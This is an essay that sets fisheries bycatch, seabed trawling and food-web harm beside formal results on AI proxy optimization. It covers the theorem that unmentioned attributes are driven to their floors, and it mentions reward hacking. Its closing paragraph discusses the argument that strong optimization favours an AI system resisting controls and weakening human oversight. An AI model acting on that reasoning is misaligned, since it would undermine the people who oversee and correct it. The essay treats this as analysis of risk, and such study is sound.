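Annual discards have probably fallen by about half since the late 1980s. The FAO first estimated 27 million tonnes for 1988–1990, then revised that to 20 million. Kelleher (2005) estimated 7.3 million for 1992–2001 in *Discards in the world's marine fisheries*, but used a different method and warned against comparing the figures. A separate reconstruction cited by Gilman and colleagues shows the trend better because it covers the whole period. In it, discards peak at around 19 million tonnes in 1989 and fall to less than 10 million by 2014.

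It is less clear that the harm has halved along with discards. More selective gear may explain part of the decline, but so may new buyers, such as fish farms that use formerly worthless species as feed. Those fish still die but no longer count as discards. Some species may also have become too scarce to catch and throw back.

The total weight of discards is a poor guide to harm. Tuna fisheries have the lowest discard rate of any group in the estimate, 5.4%, yet they are the main reason whitetip sharks are so scarce. Losing a tonne of animals does far more harm to a population of slow-breeding sharks than to one of small fish that breed within a year or two.

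Fishers gain nothing from most of this damage. Hauling in and sorting animals they will throw away wastes time, and if those animals are young fish of a valuable species, it also reduces later catches. *The future of fisheries* (Zeller and Pauly, 2004) calls this damage "collateral impacts" and repeats a comparison with clear-cutting a forest to hunt deer. It adds that, until recently, assessments and management didn't account for such effects.

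Some bycatch can be sold, which gives the crew a reason to catch it. When it can't be sold, the damage continues because avoiding bycatch takes effort that nobody pays the crew for. Bycatch caps and discard bans are attempts to change this. AI systems could presumably cause damage in the same way. A system may destroy something its objective leaves out, even when this brings it no closer to its goal, so people who look only for harm that benefits the system would miss a lot of it.

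### What a trawl does to the seabed

Observers on a boat can count shark bycatch, but they can't see most of the harm that fishing gear does to the seabed. An otter trawl is a net that two heavy boards hold open as a boat tows it. A beam trawl has a rigid beam instead of the boards, and a dredge is a frame that scrapes up shellfish. All three stir up sediment, flatten the bottom and kill worms, shellfish and other invertebrates. Animals that grow slowly and stay fixed in one place suffer most, and smaller, faster-breeding ones gradually replace them.

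Hiddink, Jennings and colleagues (2017), in *Global analysis of depletion and recovery of seabed biota after bottom trawling disturbance*, set out to measure both the damage and the recovery. They needed two kinds of study. In 46 experiments, researchers had trawled a patch of seabed and counted the animals there, which gave the depletion d, the share that a single pass removes. Another 24 studies compared places on real fishing grounds that boats trawl more or less often. From those the team could work out the recovery rate r, using this formula:

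B/K = 1 − (passes per year) × d/r

This is the joint-catch formula with trawl passes in place of fishing mortality and d in place of c. Both formulas come from Schaefer's model. Here B is the abundance of all invertebrates on a patch of seabed, and K is their abundance without trawling.

The deeper the gear digs, the more it removes:

| Gear | Depth into the seabed | Animals removed per pass |
|---|---|---|
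| Otter trawl | 2.4 cm | 6% |
| Beam trawl | 2.7 cm | 14% |
| Towed dredge | 5.5 cm | 20% |
| Hydraulic dredge | 16.1 cm | 41% |

The estimate of r for untrawled seabed was 0.82 a year. At that value, one otter-trawl pass a year leaves about 93% of seabed life, while one hydraulic-dredge pass a year leaves half. In the fishing-ground studies, each additional pass per year was associated with an average 15.5% drop in biomass. Seabed life that has lost half its biomass takes about 3.6 years to recover to 95% (uncertainty range 1.9 to 6.4 years).

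That recovery is fairly quick, but Hiddink and colleagues give several reasons for caution. They measured recovery as total biomass, and the original mix of species may take longer to return, if it returns at all. Gravel is far more vulnerable than mud or sand, probably because more large, long-lived animals grow on it. At 45% gravel, typical of the scallop-dredge studies, one pass a year was associated with a 72% drop in the number of animals. Past trawling may also have removed the most sensitive species before sampling began. No study of coral or sponge reefs met the team's standards, so the results don't cover the habitats that people worry about most.

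Most of the data come from temperate waters. *Recovery of tropical marine benthos after a trawl ban* (2021) cites a review in which only one of 70 recovery studies was tropical.

### How much of the seabed boats trawl

Amoroso, Pitcher and colleagues (2018) found in *Bottom trawl fishing footprints on the world's continental shelves* that boats had trawled 14% of the seabed in 24 regions over periods of two to six years. They were testing a suggestion by some scientists that trawlers sweep an area equal to half of the world's continental shelf every year. The regions covered 7.8 million square kilometres, down to a depth of 1,000 metres. The team used satellite tracking and logbooks, and included a region only if these records covered at least 70% of its trawling. The trawled share ranged from 0.4% off southern Chile to 81% in the Adriatic, and was 52% in the North Sea and 8% in the eastern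 Bering Sea.

Estimates of how much seabed is trawled depend heavily on the method of counting. If every square-kilometre cell with any trawling in it counts as fully trawled, the share rises from 14% to 34%. Larger cells raise it further, which helps explain why earlier estimates were so high.

Amanda Vincent, a marine biologist at the University of British Columbia, called a vessel-tracking study of trawling "an extraordinary apology for a fishing method that is really devastating" in Mongabay's *Vessel tracking data maps out the impact of trawling around the world* (2018). Vincent objected that the study covered only 18% of the world's shelf, mostly in places with advanced fisheries management. In Africa, it included only Namibia and South Africa. Vincent also thought that the tracks miss wider effects on food webs, nutrients and carbon, and compared the approach to studying a bulldozed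 forest by looking only at the bulldozer tracks.

The first objection is a good one, and the paper itself lists Southeast Asia, Brazil and the east coast of North America among the heavily fished areas it leaves out. The 24 regions it covers supply about 19.5% of the world's trawl landings, roughly in line with their share of the seabed, but this doesn't show that they are representative, because landings are almost useless as a guide to the area trawled. Boats land 70 tonnes per square kilometre of trawled seabed in the Aleutian Islands and 0.09 in the Aegean. The 14% figure therefore describes only the regions studied, and the worldwide share could well be higher.

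Amoroso largely agreed on the second point, telling Mongabay that "the footprint doesn't mean much" without maps of habitats and estimates of damage and recovery.

Pitcher, Hiddink and colleagues (2022) supplied much of that in *Trawl impacts on the relative status of biotic communities*. They updated the depletion and recovery rates for the same regions and applied the formula to each cell of about one square kilometre. Status ranges from 1 for an untrawled cell to 0 for a cell where animals of average or greater sensitivity to trawling have gone, though tougher ones may remain.

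Fifteen of the 24 regions had an average status above 0.9. Across all regions, 93% of the seabed had a status above 0.8 and 1.5% was at zero. The Adriatic averaged 0.25, with 68% of its seabed at zero. The waters west of Iberia and those between Denmark, Norway and Sweden each averaged about 0.6 and had more than a fifth of their seabed at zero.

Those averages don't show what happens to the most fragile animals. Pitcher and colleagues lacked the data to map corals and sponges, but they estimated that highly sensitive animals die out locally wherever boats trawl more than 0.35 times a year, or about once in three years. To stay above 80% of their natural abundance, such animals need around 14 years between passes. Trawling exceeded the die-out level on more than 20% of the seabed in ten regions, including every European one. A scientist who cares about the total amount of seabed life and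 one who cares about old sponge gardens can therefore both be right, even if they draw opposite conclusions from the same maps.

The share of the seabed affected by trawling also varies widely between nearby regions. *Tracking the impact of bottom trawling on benthic habitat status* (2026) found that trawling affected 7.8% of the shelf off northern Spain but up to 53% in the Gulf of Cádiz, where boats swept some spots more than 20 times a year.

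All three large studies share a core group of authors, including Ray Hilborn, so they don't independently confirm each other. Fishing companies and conservation foundations both helped fund the 2017 study. But its methods are open to inspection, and its results reflect poorly on trawling in Europe.

Pitcher and colleagues also found evidence that favours single-stock management. In regions where fleets fished most stocks below F_MSY, the average seabed status was above 0.95, and the more that fleets overfished, the worse the seabed was. The likely reason is that a fleet with a strict catch limit tows its nets over less ground. The comparison rests on only 12 regions, and rich countries with small fleets for their sea area may do well on both measures anyway. Still, a limit on the target catch probably gives considerable protection to seabed and species it does not mention. It protects slow-growing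 animals least, because a fishing rate that is safe for the target can be far too high for them.

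## Damage passed on through the food web

Fishing for anchovy leaves less food for the seabirds that live on it, even if the nets catch nothing else and never touch the seabed. Longline crews can spare some sharks by changing their hooks or fishing at a different depth, but no change of gear can prevent this loss of food, because the fleet and the birds take the same fish.

### A predator and its prey

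Adding a predator to Schaefer's model gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. The target stock is now the prey, with biomass B, and P is the number of predators. They change over time as follows:

dB/dt = rB(1 − B/K) − aBP − FB

dP/dt = eaBP − mP

The prey grow as before, but each year they lose aBP tonnes to predators and FB tonnes to the fleet. The constant a measures how good a predator is at finding prey, e is the conversion factor from food to new predators, and m is the predators' death rate. K is now the biomass the prey would reach without predators or fishing.

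Predator numbers hold steady when eaBP equals mP. Dividing both by P gives the prey biomass at which this happens:

B* = m/(ea)

Fishing mortality doesn't appear in this formula. As long as some predators survive, the prey settle at B* however hard the fleet fishes. Fishing changes the number of predators instead, which comes from setting the prey equation to zero:

P = (r(1 − B*/K) − F)/a

The stock in the earlier example has r = 0.4, K = 1,000,000 tonnes and a single-stock optimum of F = 0.2. Suppose its predators need 600,000 tonnes of prey to keep their numbers steady.

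| Fishing mortality | Prey (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Predators, compared with no fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.04 | 600,000 | 24,000 | 75% |
| 0.08 | 600,000 | 48,000 | 50% |
| 0.12 | 600,000 | 72,000 | 25% |
| 0.16 | 600,000 | 96,000 | none |
| 0.20 | 500,000 | 100,000 | none |

At 600,000 tonnes, the prey produce a surplus of 96,000 tonnes a year. The predators and the fleet share this surplus, so each tonne the fleet takes leaves one less for the predators. When fishing increases, the prey decline for a while, and predators starve or fail to breed. The prey then recover because fewer predators are eating them. The predators are gone by the time fishing mortality (F) reaches 0.16, and raising it to 0.2 adds only 4,000 tonnes to the fleet's annual catch.

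A manager who checked only the prey would see nothing wrong, because the stock never settles below B_MSY. Until the predators are gone, it stays at 60% of K, the more cautious target that Pauly and Froese suggest. People looking for side effects of an AI system could make the same mistake if they examined only what the system acts on directly.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the predators eat nothing else, never get full, and have no other limit on their numbers, such as a shortage of nesting sites. It also assumes that they take the same sizes of fish as the fleet, in the same places, and that the ocean never changes. The results also depend heavily on the threshold of 600,000 tonnes. A predator that can maintain its numbers at 300,000 tonnes, perhaps because it has other food, still has 29% of its natural numbers at F = 0.2. In this model, fishing at F_MSY wipes out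 only predators that need at least half of K.

More detailed models give some support to the idea that predators absorb much of the effect of fishing. *The importance of including predation in fish population models* (Tyrrell, Link and Moustahfid, 2011) describes simulations of what would happen if fishing stopped in the eastern Bering Sea. For five of six species, a model that included predators predicted a much smaller increase than a single-species model, because the predators also multiplied and ate much of the gain.

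Tyrrell and colleagues also found that assessments usually underestimate how many forage fish and shrimp predators eat. For northern shrimp off the northeastern United States, a natural mortality of 0.6 was more likely than the 0.25 then in use. Counting predation generally makes biomass targets more cautious, and in one study of Atlantic herring it raised B_MSY by 62%.

### Every species at its own maximum

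Real food webs contain many predators and prey, and fleets often catch both. Ecosim, a widely used program, simulates how biomass moves through such a web as fishing changes. In *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment*, Walters, Christensen and colleagues (2005) used it to test what would happen if managers succeeded in fishing every species at its own F_MSY at the same time. They ran the simulations on 11 model ecosystems that they had fitted to long records of real ones. The model ecosystems generally deteriorated severely, especially through the loss of top predators.

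Catches were often much higher or much lower than the single-species predictions, and a species' place in the food chain didn't reliably indicate which. Fishing at 70% of F_MSY gave better results overall.

The National Research Council points out that the simulated fleets also fished hard for forage species. Real fleets had only lightly fished these species, which predators could have eaten when other prey became scarce. The top predators therefore suffered from fishing and hunger at the same time. The study is a warning about applying the single-species rule everywhere, not a description of what fleets had already done.

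BCcampus' *Tutorial* (2023), a teaching exercise based on the same method, calculates F_MSY for species in an invented ecosystem, Anchovy Bay. It does this twice, first with all other species held at their current numbers and then with them free to respond. For shrimp, holding the other species fixed gives a maximum catch four times as large as letting them respond, because it leaves out competition from the shrimp's predators. For anchovy, the error is in the other direction. F_MSY is 0.29 with the other species fixed and at least 0.58 when they can respond, probably because anchovy fishing leaves fewer predators to eat the remaining anchovy.

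A manager who cared only about anchovy would therefore fish harder after switching to the better model. Understanding the food web protects predators only if the manager also wants to keep them. The same is presumably true of an AI system with an incomplete objective, since a more accurate model of the world could help it find gains that harm whatever the objective leaves out.

In *Effectiveness of lobster fisheries management in New Zealand and Nova Scotia*, Eddy, Araújo and colleagues (2016) used models of the ecosystems in New Zealand's Cook Strait and off Nova Scotia. They found that fishing every group at its own MSY rate produced a larger total catch than the sum of the separate MSYs. Maximizing the total catch did far more ecological damage, and in the Nova Scotia model it caused sharks, other large predators and lobsters to collapse.

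Single-species targets can also conflict with each other. *Mixed-fishery or ecosystem conundrum?* used an ecosystem model to study North Sea cod, haddock and whiting, which the same boats catch. In the model, the three stocks could not all produce their single-species MSY at once, and the main difficulty was that whiting responded in contradictory ways. Managers would have had to choose between the stocks even if they had no other goals. At the time, the European Commission intended to bring each stock to MSY independently by 2015.

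### The dispute over forage fish

Forage fish supplied about a quarter of reported marine landings in 2015, so it matters a great deal how often fishing them harms their predators. Two studies in *Science* in 2011 suggested that managers should be concerned about this harm. Using ecosystem models, Anthony Smith and colleagues concluded that fleets could fish these species well below F_MSY, lose only 20% of the catch, and leave predators appreciably better off. The two-equation model above predicts a smaller benefit, since giving up 20% of its maximum catch restores only a sixth of the predators.

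Cury, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *Global Seabird Response to Forage Fish Depletion*, compared field data on breeding success and food supply for 14 seabird species in seven ecosystems. When prey fell below about a third of the largest biomass on record, the birds bred less successfully and less predictably. In Schaefer's model, a third of K is below B_MSY, so a stock at its target would usually leave the birds enough food. But forage fish stocks fluctuate widely, so one that averages its target biomass can still fall well below the birds' threshold in some years.

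In 2012 a task force for the Lenfest Ocean Program, which included Cury, relied heavily on Ecosim models in recommending much lighter fishing of forage species. Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues (2017) objected in *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?* that these models left out much of what determines whether fishing affects predators. Striped bass off Massachusetts, for example, eat menhaden averaging 8.4 centimetres, whereas the fishery takes menhaden averaging 28. If ocean conditions determine how many young menhaden there are, catching the adults does not reduce the bass's food supply.

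Forage fish populations also fluctuate widely without fishing. Hilborn and colleagues cite a model of brown pelicans on the US West Coast that included these natural fluctuations. With fishing, the modeled pelican population had a 5.3% chance of falling below half its natural level, compared with 4.5% without fishing.

The team also looked for the effect in historical records of 50 pairs of US predators and prey. Predators grew significantly faster when prey were more abundant in only four or five pairs (the paper gives both numbers). But in close to half of the pairs, the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial effect, so this is weaker evidence of safety than the low count suggests. Donations from 27 fishing groups and companies supported some of the work.

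The task force defended its report in a letter, *The strong connection between forage fish and their predators* (Pikitch, Boersma and colleagues, 2017). The critics' reply, in Saving Seafood's *Authors of Recent Research on Forage Fish Respond to Criticism* (2017), narrowed the disagreement considerably. The critics wrote that they had never claimed forage fishing was harmless, only that its effect depended on the biology of each case. They believed both sides accepted that some predators depend heavily on forage fish and others don't.

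The critics had a good case against the models. Two members of the task force had themselves written that such models often represent predators in too little detail. Carl Walters, who developed Ecosim and joined the critics, said that earlier uses had made top predators seem far more sensitive to forage fishing than historical data showed. *Predictions from simple predator-prey theory about impacts of harvesting forage fishes* (Walters, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) had already found that even simple models give widely different answers depending on their assumptions, such as where predators can reach their prey. Smith and Hilborn both co-authored it. The same criticism applies equally to the two-equation model above.

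*Evaluating impacts of forage fish abundance on marine predators* (Free, Jensen and Hilborn, 2021), a later test with better statistics, covered 45 populations of predatory fish, seabirds and marine mammals in five regions. Only six grew faster when they had more prey, and seven grew more slowly. To check whether their method could miss a real effect, the researchers ran it on simulated populations, and it detected 77% to 99% of the effects they had built in. Sea temperature explained changes in predator growth better than prey did.

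Those simulations assumed that the prey count measured what the predators could reach. Northern fur seals on St. George Island in the Bering Sea show why that assumption matters. The pollock stock as a whole has been fairly stable, but local declines have forced the seals to spend more energy finding food, and they have bred less successfully. Free and colleagues think the statistical link between more abundant pollock and worse outcomes for these seals is probably misleading. They suggest that restricting fishing near breeding sites could help such animals more than lowering the catch across the whole stock.

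Zhang, Chen and Ren (2016), in *An evaluation of implementing long-term MSY in ecosystem-based fisheries management*, also found little harm to other stocks when they simulated a fishery that took a single species without bycatch. In their size-spectrum model, body size largely determines who eats whom. The target stock fared worse, and collapsed at low fishing mortality. It withstood much heavier fishing when the fishery also caught other species, probably because this removed some of its predators.

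The evidence suggests that moderate fishing of a forage stock rarely does detectable harm to predators that range widely and eat many things. It is much less reassuring about animals that must feed near a breeding colony. It is also of little use for judging heavier fishing, because all five regions in the 2021 study have managed their forage fish fairly well. Free and colleagues accept that predators must suffer once prey become scarce enough, and suggest that existing management may have kept the stocks above that level. A US National Science Foundation research centre funded the 2021 study, under the direction of the centre's industry advisory board. Hilborn, an author of both this study and the 2017 one, has also received support from a trade body for fishmeal producers. Independent tests in poorly managed regions would therefore be especially useful.

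### What followed the loss of cod

Damage also spreads down the food web. When fishing removes a top predator, its prey may increase, the animals those prey eat may decline, and so on down the chain. Ecologists call this a trophic cascade.

One of the best-known marine examples comes from the eastern Scotian Shelf, off Nova Scotia, where cod and other large bottom-dwelling fish collapsed around 1990. *Trophic cascades in a formerly cod-dominated ecosystem* (Frank et al., 2005) describes what followed. Small fish, shrimp and snow crab, which the large fish had eaten, became much more abundant. The larger zooplankton, small drifting animals that the small fish eat, declined, and the microscopic algae that zooplankton graze on increased. These trends come from a single place, and cold water may explain part of the rise in crab and shrimp. But temperature alone wouldn't easily produce alternating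 rises and falls at four levels of the food web.

Whalers greatly reduced the number of large whales in the North Pacific. The National Research Council describes a hypothesis that killer whales that had hunted them then turned to other marine mammals and set off a new cascade. If so, a regulator who tried to list every species that whaling would harm would probably have missed the species harmed this way.

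Cascades can take decades to reverse, partly because large predators multiply slowly. In an example using the two-equation model, predators die at a rate of 0.1 a year and fishing has reduced them to 5% of their natural numbers. If all fishing stops, the prey can't grow beyond K, which limits the predators' growth rate to about 0.067 a year. The predators therefore need at least 34 years to return to half of their natural numbers.

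That model at least guarantees a recovery. Real cod may face another obstacle that ecologists call cultivation-depensation. Adult cod eat herring, and adult herring may eat young cod or compete with them for food. When a fleet removes the adult cod, herring multiply and fewer young cod survive. Free and colleagues cite strong evidence for this effect in North Atlantic cod and herring, and their results support it for one area off Newfoundland. If the effect is strong enough, cod can stay scarce long after fishing stops. Cold water and other causes also delayed the recovery of northern cod.

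People also adapt to the changed ecosystem. Eddy and colleagues cite research attributing Nova Scotia's recent high lobster catches to the loss of predators after the cod collapse. By 2012 lobster was the province's most valuable export fishery, worth $373.5 million. The National Research Council points out that rebuilding cod would reduce lobster numbers in the long run, so lobster fishers would bear part of the cost of repairing damage another fishery did.

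## When optimizing part of what matters lowers the whole

More cod off Nova Scotia would mean fewer lobsters, so people there can't maximize both. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines trade-offs like this one in the abstract, including when optimizing for only some of the things people want will leave them worse off overall.

The model describes the world as a list of attributes, each a number that the principal would like to be higher, such as tonnes of fish landed or pairs of breeding seabirds. True utility, U, measures how good a state of the world is and goes up whenever any attribute goes up. A constraint function, C, also goes up with every attribute. It measures how far a state is over or under a fixed budget of resources, so a state is feasible only if C is zero or less. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

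The designer can't list everything that matters, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, and the model assumes only that it stays within feasible states and eventually raises the proxy to its highest feasible level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. True utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the designer can measure only revenue and engagement, and has the system maximize their sum as a proxy for true utility. If no attribute can fall below zero, the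 system ends with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulations, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

### Why unmentioned attributes end at their floors

By Theorem 1 in the paper, if the process settles at a final state s*, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted attribute k ends above its floor, let j be an attribute the proxy includes, and write e_k and e_j for one unit of each.

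1. The robot can lower k by a small amount ε without reaching the floor. C goes up with every attribute, so lowering k frees some of the budget: C(s* − εe_k) < 0.
2. C is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. The robot can therefore raise j by some small amount δ and still stay within the budget: C(s* − εe_k + δe_j) ≤ 0.
3. The proxy doesn't depend on k, and it goes up with j. The new state therefore has a higher proxy value than s*.

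But the robot was supposed to have brought the proxy to its maximum at s*, so k can't have ended above its floor.

The argument holds no matter how much k the robot gives up for each unit of j, because the robot will make even a terrible trade if it raises the proxy. The argument also applies to any optimization method, but it doesn't show how long the process takes or that the final state is bad.

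### An example with two attributes

Let x be a fleet's catch and y the number of seabirds, both in arbitrary units with a floor of zero. True value is x + y, and the constraint is x² + y² ≤ 100. The proxy is x alone. Starting from (6, 6), suppose the optimizer leaves y alone until it has to give some up:

| State (x, y) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 6 | 12 |
| (8, 6) | 8 | 14 |
| (9, 4.4) | 9 | 13.4 |
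| (9.74, 2.26) | 9.74 | 12 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |

Between (6, 6) and (8, 6) there is spare budget, so catch can increase without reducing the number of birds, and everyone gains. After that, each increase in x requires a cut in y. The loss is about 1.3 units of birds per extra unit of catch at (8, 6), and about 7 when x reaches 9.9. True value doesn't drop below its starting level until x passes 9.74, which is 97% of the maximum x, so an optimizer that stopped slightly early would have done no net harm.

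Starting from (4, 4), the same optimizer with the same proxy also ends at (10, 0). Here true value was only 8 at the start, so the principal ends up better off. The birds are gone in both cases, but whether true value falls overall depends on the starting point.

### How far the value can fall

In the example the fall stops at 10 because there can't be fewer than zero birds. Theorem 2 concerns what happens as floors get lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define optimization as u-costly if it ends with true utility at or below some level u. They prove that two conditions are equivalent:

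- For every u, the set of states with C ≤ 0 and U ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every proxy that leaves something out and every unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor for that attribute makes optimization u-costly.

A set of states is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. Here, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction will either require more resources than are available or lower its value below u. This tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that each further unit adds less value for the resources it uses.

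Compactness leads to large losses because, if the feasible states with true utility of at least u form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. The exchange from Theorem 1 can raise the proxy value above that maximum, provided there is still room to lower the attribute the proxy omits. So the feasible states with the highest proxy values must lie outside the set, where true utility is below u.

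The constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 illustrates this. The circle doesn't, because y² grows again once y drops below zero, so lowering y further frees nothing. With a floor of 0 for y, the optimizer reaches x = 4.25, and true value is also 4.25. With a floor of −10, it reaches x = 4.32, and true value is about −5.7. Lowering the floor therefore raises x by 0.07 and reduces true value for the principal by almost 10.

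### Conditions that fit the loss better

That second constraint comes from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique that accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition to add to it. Compactness is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any loss. The set in the circle example is compact, yet an optimizer that starts at (4, 4) leaves the principal better off. Theorem 2 describes how bad the outcome would be if the floors were low enough, but real floors may not be that low.

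Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. With such a function, the set of feasible states whose utility is at least that bound includes states with arbitrarily low attributes, so it is unbounded and not compact. Neth gives the example of passing x + y through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The ranking of states and the optimizer's behaviour stay the same, so the harm does too, but compactness now fails. This matters for fisheries, where someone could reasonably think that a dead sea is the worst outcome and that it is finitely bad.

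Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that at least one unmentioned attribute be above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Under this condition, Theorem 1 implies that maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, requires that some unmentioned attribute be above its floor today, and that its fall to the floor would leave the world worse than today whatever happened to everything else. Optimizing the proxy must then leave the world worse than it is today.

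| | Start at (6, 6) | Start at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | holds | holds |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |
| True value, start to end | 12 to 10 | 8 to 10 |

Only Actual Balance separates the two cases. One could object that it comes close to assuming its conclusion, since Theorem 1 establishes the fall to the floor and Actual Balance makes that fall bad. I think this is less of a defect than it sounds, because people can at least argue about whether Actual Balance is true of a particular fishery. A conservationist would probably say that a Pacific with no oceanic whitetip sharks would be worse than today's, however much tuna the fleets landed. Someone who sees the sea mainly as a source of food might disagree, and for that person the theorem gives no reason to worry about sharks.

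Neth also gives a way to decide how much avoiding a proxy is worth. The ideal proxy loss is the difference between the best feasible value and the value at the proxy's maximum. In the circle example, the best state is about (7.1, 7.1), worth 14.1, so the loss is 4.1. Surveying the birds and managing for both attributes is worthwhile if it costs less than that, even starting from (4, 4), where optimizing the proxy improves on the status quo.

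### Including every attribute with the wrong weights

Even a proxy that includes everything people care about may weigh those attributes differently than they do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such proxies, calling them tradeoff proxies if they go up with every attribute people care about. The paper assumes that the feasible states form a bounded set with an outer frontier, where raising one attribute requires lowering another. It proves that, for any level of value η, optimizing some tradeoff proxy leads to a state worth η or less if and only if some frontier state is worth η or less.

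Their example is a restaurant run by an AI agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. A proxy that increases with both can still be highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

In the circle example, the frontier is the arc from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and its worst points are the two ends, each worth 10. A proxy that includes the birds can do as badly as one that leaves them out, but only if its weights are far off. If the optimizer maximizes x + 0.5y, giving birds half their proper weight, it ends near (8.9, 4.5) with a true value of 13.4, only 5% below the best possible. With a tenth of the proper weight, it ends near (9.95, 1), worth 10.9. The theorem guarantees that harmful weights exist, but a designer who gets the weights roughly right may lose little.

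Total catastrophe, where optimization ends at the worst feasible state, is possible only if the set of feasible states has an odd shape, of a kind the paper describes as "not terribly natural". Some state on the frontier must have no feasible state that is lower on at least one attribute and no higher on the rest. The quarter-circle doesn't meet this condition because (0, 0) is feasible and lower than everything else.

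Cross and colleagues also looked at proxies that agree with human values almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible outcomes. It values three of them exactly as people do but rates the fourth, a collision, as perfect, so a strong optimizer will cause the collision. They prove that in a world that varies continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists for any nonzero limit on how often it may disagree with human values. The proof adds a narrow spike to the proxy at the worst state. They acknowledge that this construction isn't natural and doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a proxy.

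### Are the trade-offs really there?

All of these results assume an optimizer that can vary the attributes freely until resources run out. Some alignment researchers think the results depend mostly on this assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell made the constraint increase with every attribute, which guarantees trade-offs. In practice, many things that people value tend to rise and fall together, at least in the states of the world that are easy to reach. It may be hard to raise two or three of them without also raising a fourth that the objective omits. On this view, a slightly wrong proxy is safe with a weak optimizer, because it takes skill to raise some attributes while lowering others.

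Fishing provides some support for this, since Pitcher and colleagues found the seabed in better condition where fleets kept most stocks below F_MSY.

The objection is less reassuring about very capable systems, since more skill leaves a smaller margin for error. People who raise it usually add that methods for teaching AI systems what people want should improve too. The question is then whether those methods will improve fast enough to keep up with the systems' skill, and neither theorem helps predict that.

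*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws pessimistic conclusions from mathematical work that compares the true goal with the error, meaning the proxy minus the goal. If very large values are more common for the goal than for the error, selecting hard on the proxy still finds good outcomes. If very large errors are more common, selection increasingly finds cases where the proxy is badly wrong, and past some point the true goal declines. Maier and colleagues consider this decline a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any direction that the proxy doesn't constrain. They also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance without knowing the true goal. I find the second claim more convincing than the first. Not knowing which case applies is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the harmful case is the usual one.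 *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the more moderate position that harm depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and that stronger optimization doesn't always make things worse.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also traces the danger to competence. It contrasts a robot with random controls, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to suit a random goal. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing almost any fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want or limits the agent's abilities. It notes that most reward hacking in earlier studies was benign, and that designers could typically fix it by changing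 the objective.

### Harm by trade-off and harm as a by-product

Theorem 1 applies only to harm by trade-off, in which reducing an attribute that the objective omits frees something the optimizer can use. Most bycatch is harm as a by-product, since killing a whitetip shark doesn't help a longline crew catch more tuna.

By-product harm stops at a different level. In the joint-catch example, the slow-growing sharks face a quarter of the tuna's fishing mortality and settle at half their unfished numbers. The fleet has no reason to fish harder, because it is already fishing at F_MSY. Theorem 1, which would put the sharks at zero, doesn't apply because having fewer sharks doesn't leave room for more tuna.

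By-product harm can still wipe out a species, but whether it does depends on the species' biology and the fishing rate, and the optimizer isn't looking for ways to catch the last few animals. If a crew can avoid sharks without giving anything up, a small fine or bonus might be enough to persuade them. When the harm benefits the optimizer, the incentive has to outweigh that benefit.

Food-web harm is harder to classify. An anchovy fleet doesn't need the seabirds to disappear, and at any fixed fishing rate their numbers settle at some level. But the fleet and the birds depend on the same fish, so a larger catch leaves less for the birds. In the two-equation predator model, a manager who kept raising F to get the largest sustained catch would drive the predators to zero, as in Theorem 1. They survive only if the manager chooses to stop at a lower rate.

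Fisheries have also produced clear cases of harm by trade-off. Basking sharks, enormous fish that eat plankton, used to be abundant off Canada's Pacific coast. They often got caught in salmon nets and badly damaged them, so the federal government set out to eradicate the sharks to protect the salmon fishery, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Eradication programme threatens Basking shark*. In 1955 the fisheries department fitted a patrol boat, the Comox Post, with a blade for cutting the sharks apart. Newspapers were delighted, and one called the shark a "salmon-killing monster", as The Tyee (2006) recounts. The crew also occasionally shot seals and sea lions.

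A student project, UBC Wiki's *Endangered basking sharks* (2021), gives an estimate of 413 sharks killed under the programme. A Government of Canada status report describes the Pacific population as having "virtually disappeared" and attributes this to the programme, bycatch, and commercial and recreational killing. Because the decline had several causes, it isn't a clean test of the theorem, but the mechanism matches. Fewer sharks meant fewer torn nets, so every shark removed was a gain to a department that counted only salmon.

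Harm can also change from one kind to the other. When fish farms began buying formerly worthless species as feed, catching them stopped being a nuisance and started to earn money, though the fish and the nets were the same.

### Which AI cases resemble which

The recommender system fits the trade-off model well, because a feed slot given to clickbait can't also go to something more worthwhile. The model also fits an AI system that has a fixed amount of computing time and skips every check its score doesn't include. Human oversight could end up like the basking sharks. Maier and colleagues argue that controls on an AI system rule out some of its highest-scoring courses of action, so strong optimization favours resisting the controls. If so, the system would gain directly from weakening oversight, and mild discouragement wouldn't be enough to prevent that.

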